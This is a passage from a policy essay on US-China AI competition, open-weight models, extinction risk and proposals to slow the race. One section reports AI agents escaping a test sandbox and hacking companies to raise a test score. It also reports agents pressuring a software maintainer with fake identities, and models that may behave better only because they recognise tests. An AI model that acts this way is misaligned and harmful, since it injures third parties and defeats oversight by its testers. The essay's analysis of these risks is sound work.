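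Khosla agreed with Sacks but added immigration policy, which is at least a plausible cause over a longer period. Moonshot's co-founder Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then built his company in Beijing. One career is weak evidence, and he may have wanted to go home anyway. He also left well before the policies Khosla complained about, so they can't explain Kimi K3, though they might help explain its successors.

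Chips rented abroad, possible distillation and good engineering explain Kimi K3 better than American regulation does. Khosla's proposals at least partly address the first two, so it is strange that he endorsed Sacks' diagnosis instead.

### The American lead, and what is left of the case for closed models

The size of the lead depends on what one measures.

| Measure | How far the best open-weight models trail |
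|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka (2026) gives the shortest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, based on when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337 on December 3, 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. The four-month average is from the research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Epoch AI published this cybersecurity estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

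The real lead is probably a little longer than three months. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka acknowledges. Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. But even ten months is a small lead in a contest that Khosla expects to decide the world's political system.

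The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi. This considerably weakens the argument for a ban. In 2024, when Khosla was lobbying, Meta was giving away a model only 71 days behind the best closed ones, and Chinese companies could build on it. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026, Chinese companies already had something better. A ban would have denied them very little, though they might still learn a few tricks from Ergo's design.

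Khosla's argument still applies to American models that are better than Kimi. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, its current best, China would gain perhaps three months of progress, and more in hacking. That is a good reason to keep the model closed until Chinese open models catch up, but not forever. Stopping chip sales to China doesn't require closing models. Dario Amodei opposes selling chips to China but says he has nothing against open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

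A ban could work against Khosla's larger aim. If American companies can't offer their best models for download, a hospital in Nairobi that wants to run a model on its own computers will choose a Chinese one. That would spread China's values, if supplying AI does spread the supplier's values. Horowitz similarly complains that closed American models let China set the values inside the models everyone uses. Khosla could answer that downloads carry little influence, as he suggested at Stanford. But then China gains little influence from giving Kimi away, and the main remaining worry is what China can do with the technology.

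In December 2024 Khosla told Joaquin, "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't." That has largely happened. American companies can now download the best open-weight models from China, and some have found them useful. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model in its defense when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July 2026.

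## The case that loss of control is as great a danger or greater

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By the next day his post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) records. His worry is about future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*

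Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano and Irving both helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which Khosla cited in 2024 as a reason for optimism.

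These figures are judgements. Irving writes that he is "not claiming precision", and that his 50% reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved. People who choose to work on AI safety were also probably more worried than most to begin with. But AI researchers in general are concerned too. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that in a survey of thousands of them by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording.

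These numbers are too rough to prove that rogue AI is a greater danger than China, but they are still a serious problem for Khosla's asteroid comparison. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the chance would be about one in 10,000 per decade, which is a hundred times the asteroid figure for a whole century.

### Fearing both dangers

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked companies without being asked to. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar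 swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Khosla opposed that pause too. But Amodei thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

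He is no dove on China. A Chinese lead, he wrote, would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they got away with it they could dominate democracies militarily. He would therefore let the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead allows, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*

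The lead over the best Chinese models is probably a few months, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. The rest of that time would have to come from a bigger lead or from China slowing down as well. Amodei wants Washington to pursue both, by ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by seeking an agreement with Beijing.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk backed the slowdown, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. None of them wants what Irving wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November sequel, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on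 AI that improves itself.

Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, fears both dangers too. He has accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot of involvement in human rights abuses. But in letters to their chief executives he wrote, "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology", according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Khosla assumes that the country with the best AI will be able to use it as it likes, but a country wouldn't win anything by building the best AI if it then lost control of it.

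### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

Other critics question how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard thinks the danger is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a higher benchmark score does not provide. He says a specific gap could be serious, for example if China could launch cyberattacks that the United States could neither detect nor recover from. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a similar complaint, likening Anthropic's papers on the subject to religious doctrine.

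This objection weakens Khosla's argument more than Amodei's. Amodei's concern is military domination, which is at least a definite harm. Khosla mostly expects China to gain influence by exporting services and then to spread its values, which would take longer and require more to go right for Beijing. But nobody has demonstrated extinction by AI either, so anyone who wants every step of the argument about China spelled out should ask the same of Hubinger.

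Bauschard also warns that the race could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, they might move against Taiwan or try to sabotage the American effort while they still could. Khosla should take this seriously, since he expects a declining China to become desperate and more dangerous, and a China losing the AI race would be in much the same position.

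President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown in September, according to Smith, and Leavy (2026) takes his side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The opponents' best argument is that a slowdown restrains only the people who agree to it. If American companies wait six months and Moonshot doesn't, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps in an open-weight model that nobody can recall. The world then has run the same risk of rogue AI with less American influence over the result. I find no good answer to this if the United States slows down alone for longer than its lead. The argument is much weaker against a slowdown that China joins.

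### What misbehaving AI systems show so far

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's own systems during a routine test (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. They had also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026). In an October follow-up, AISI found that Anthropic's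 Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, although, when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its model training. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

These cases show that an AI system can attack people without being sentient or malevolent. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score. The cases also show that two expert organizations failed to contain the systems they were testing. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI called its incident evidence of "a shift in the risk landscape" because the harm came from the agents' own unauthorized actions rather than from a person misusing them.

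The break-ins don't show that extinction is likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. People caught the agents in both cases, and the damage was small. An AI would need far more capability to kill everyone, and it would probably have to keep going while governments tried to stop it. No one can work out the odds of extinction from a few break-ins.

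Amodei infers that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. Capability is certainly growing, so the danger depends on whether misalignment shrinks fast enough to compensate. The evidence on that is ambiguous. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. The drop in attacks may therefore reflect improved behavior or only an improved ability to recognize tests.

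### Does racing raise the risk?

Khosla thinks researchers can solve the safety problems while the AI race continues. Many of the people working at the companies in that race disagree. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder points out that they wanted the ability to slow the research if necessary and did not ask for a pause.

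They argue that no company or country can risk slowing down alone. A lab that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to overtake it, so every lab tests less than it would without rivals. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios.

The signatories have interests too. Most work for the leading companies, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help those companies keep their lead. But they also tend to own stock in companies whose value depends on rapid progress, so it is not obvious whether they would benefit from a slowdown.

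Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. If that is right, promises to slow down are worth little without enforcement. But whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believed that racing had a substantial chance of killing them, each would prefer to slow down as long as the other did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Players in a stag hunt mainly need confidence in each other, which is easier to provide than enforcement. So it matters that China's leaders take the risk seriously, and Smith argues that the safety movement needs to make China "properly scared".

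### Could anyone check a treaty?

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Khosla says nobody could verify how a country uses AI, and he is largely right. A trained model is a file that can run in an ordinary data center, and no inspector could be sure that a Chinese ministry wasn't using one for propaganda.

A slowdown treaty would mostly restrict training, which is harder to hide because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can roughly show a data center's capacity, as they did for Huawei's, but they can't show what the chips are doing. A treaty would therefore also need people or monitoring equipment inside the data centers.

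Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same access as employees, who would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, which shows that the arrangement is practical for a willing company, but it would be harder to apply to an unwilling one. Khanna has asked the three Chinese companies whether they would allow independent inspections, and has proposed that American and Chinese scientists develop verification technology together. The companies had ignored his earlier request to join a slowdown.

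Inspectors might also steal secrets, and as algorithms improve, a developer can do more with fewer chips, so any limit on computing power would need regular tightening. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much in 1987 as the United States and China do now, and they agreed to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants. Khosla wants America to guard its best AI as closely as nuclear technology, so it is odd that he gives up so quickly on the kind of inspection nuclear powers have accepted.

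Beijing's first response to Amodei was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. That is a fair description of the essay. The two aims are consistent in theory, since a bigger lead gives American companies more room to slow down, but it is hard to persuade China to accept them. A Straits Times letter-writer doubted in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

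Later in September, though, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less cooperation than inspections, but it suggests that Beijing objected to Amodei's terms rather than to all cooperation. Khosla is right that nobody could verify a slowdown today. The signatories of the July statement, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agree that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools", and they want governments to start building them.

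### When a slowdown pays

Khosla argues that because China is the greater danger, we should not slow down. That doesn't follow, because the decision depends on how much slowing down would change each danger, not on which danger is greater overall. Wearing a seat belt is still worthwhile even though heart disease kills far more people than car crashes.

A slowdown pays if

*fall in the chance of losing control × badness of losing control > rise in the chance of Chinese dominance × badness of Chinese dominance*

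Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese dominance has a harm of 1 and losing control of AI has a harm of 10, and that if the race continues, the chance of Chinese dominance is 20% and the chance of losing control is 1%. The expected loss is then 0.20 from China and 0.10 from AI, so China is the greater danger, as Khosla says. The table shows what three different slowdowns would do.

| Slowdown | Chance of losing control | Chance of Chinese dominance | Benefit | Cost |
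|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries slow down | 1% → 0.5% | 20% → 23% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The United States slows down alone | 1% → 0.9% | 20% → 40% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Both slow down, but rogue AI is as unlikely as an asteroid | 0.0001% → 0.00005% | 20% → 23% | 0.000005 | 0.03 |

In the first case the slowdown is worth it, even though China is the greater danger both before and after, so someone could accept Khosla's ranking and still favor a slowdown. In the second case the slowdown is a bad mistake, and in the third it is pointless. Khosla's opposition to a slowdown therefore depends on the asteroid comparison, or on the belief that China would never take part.

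The formula can also count against a slowdown. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate should still oppose one that merely hands the lead to a less careful Chinese lab, because that might raise the chance of losing control.

The formula leaves out the benefits of AI that a slowdown would delay, such as better medical care, and Khosla would be right to object. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation, though he says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Suppose delaying AI medicine by a year caused a million deaths. If losing control means extinction, the half-point cut in the first case would save over 40 million lives, far more than the delay would lose. If rogue AI is as unlikely as an asteroid strike, halving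 the risk would save only about 4,000, and the delay would be indefensible.
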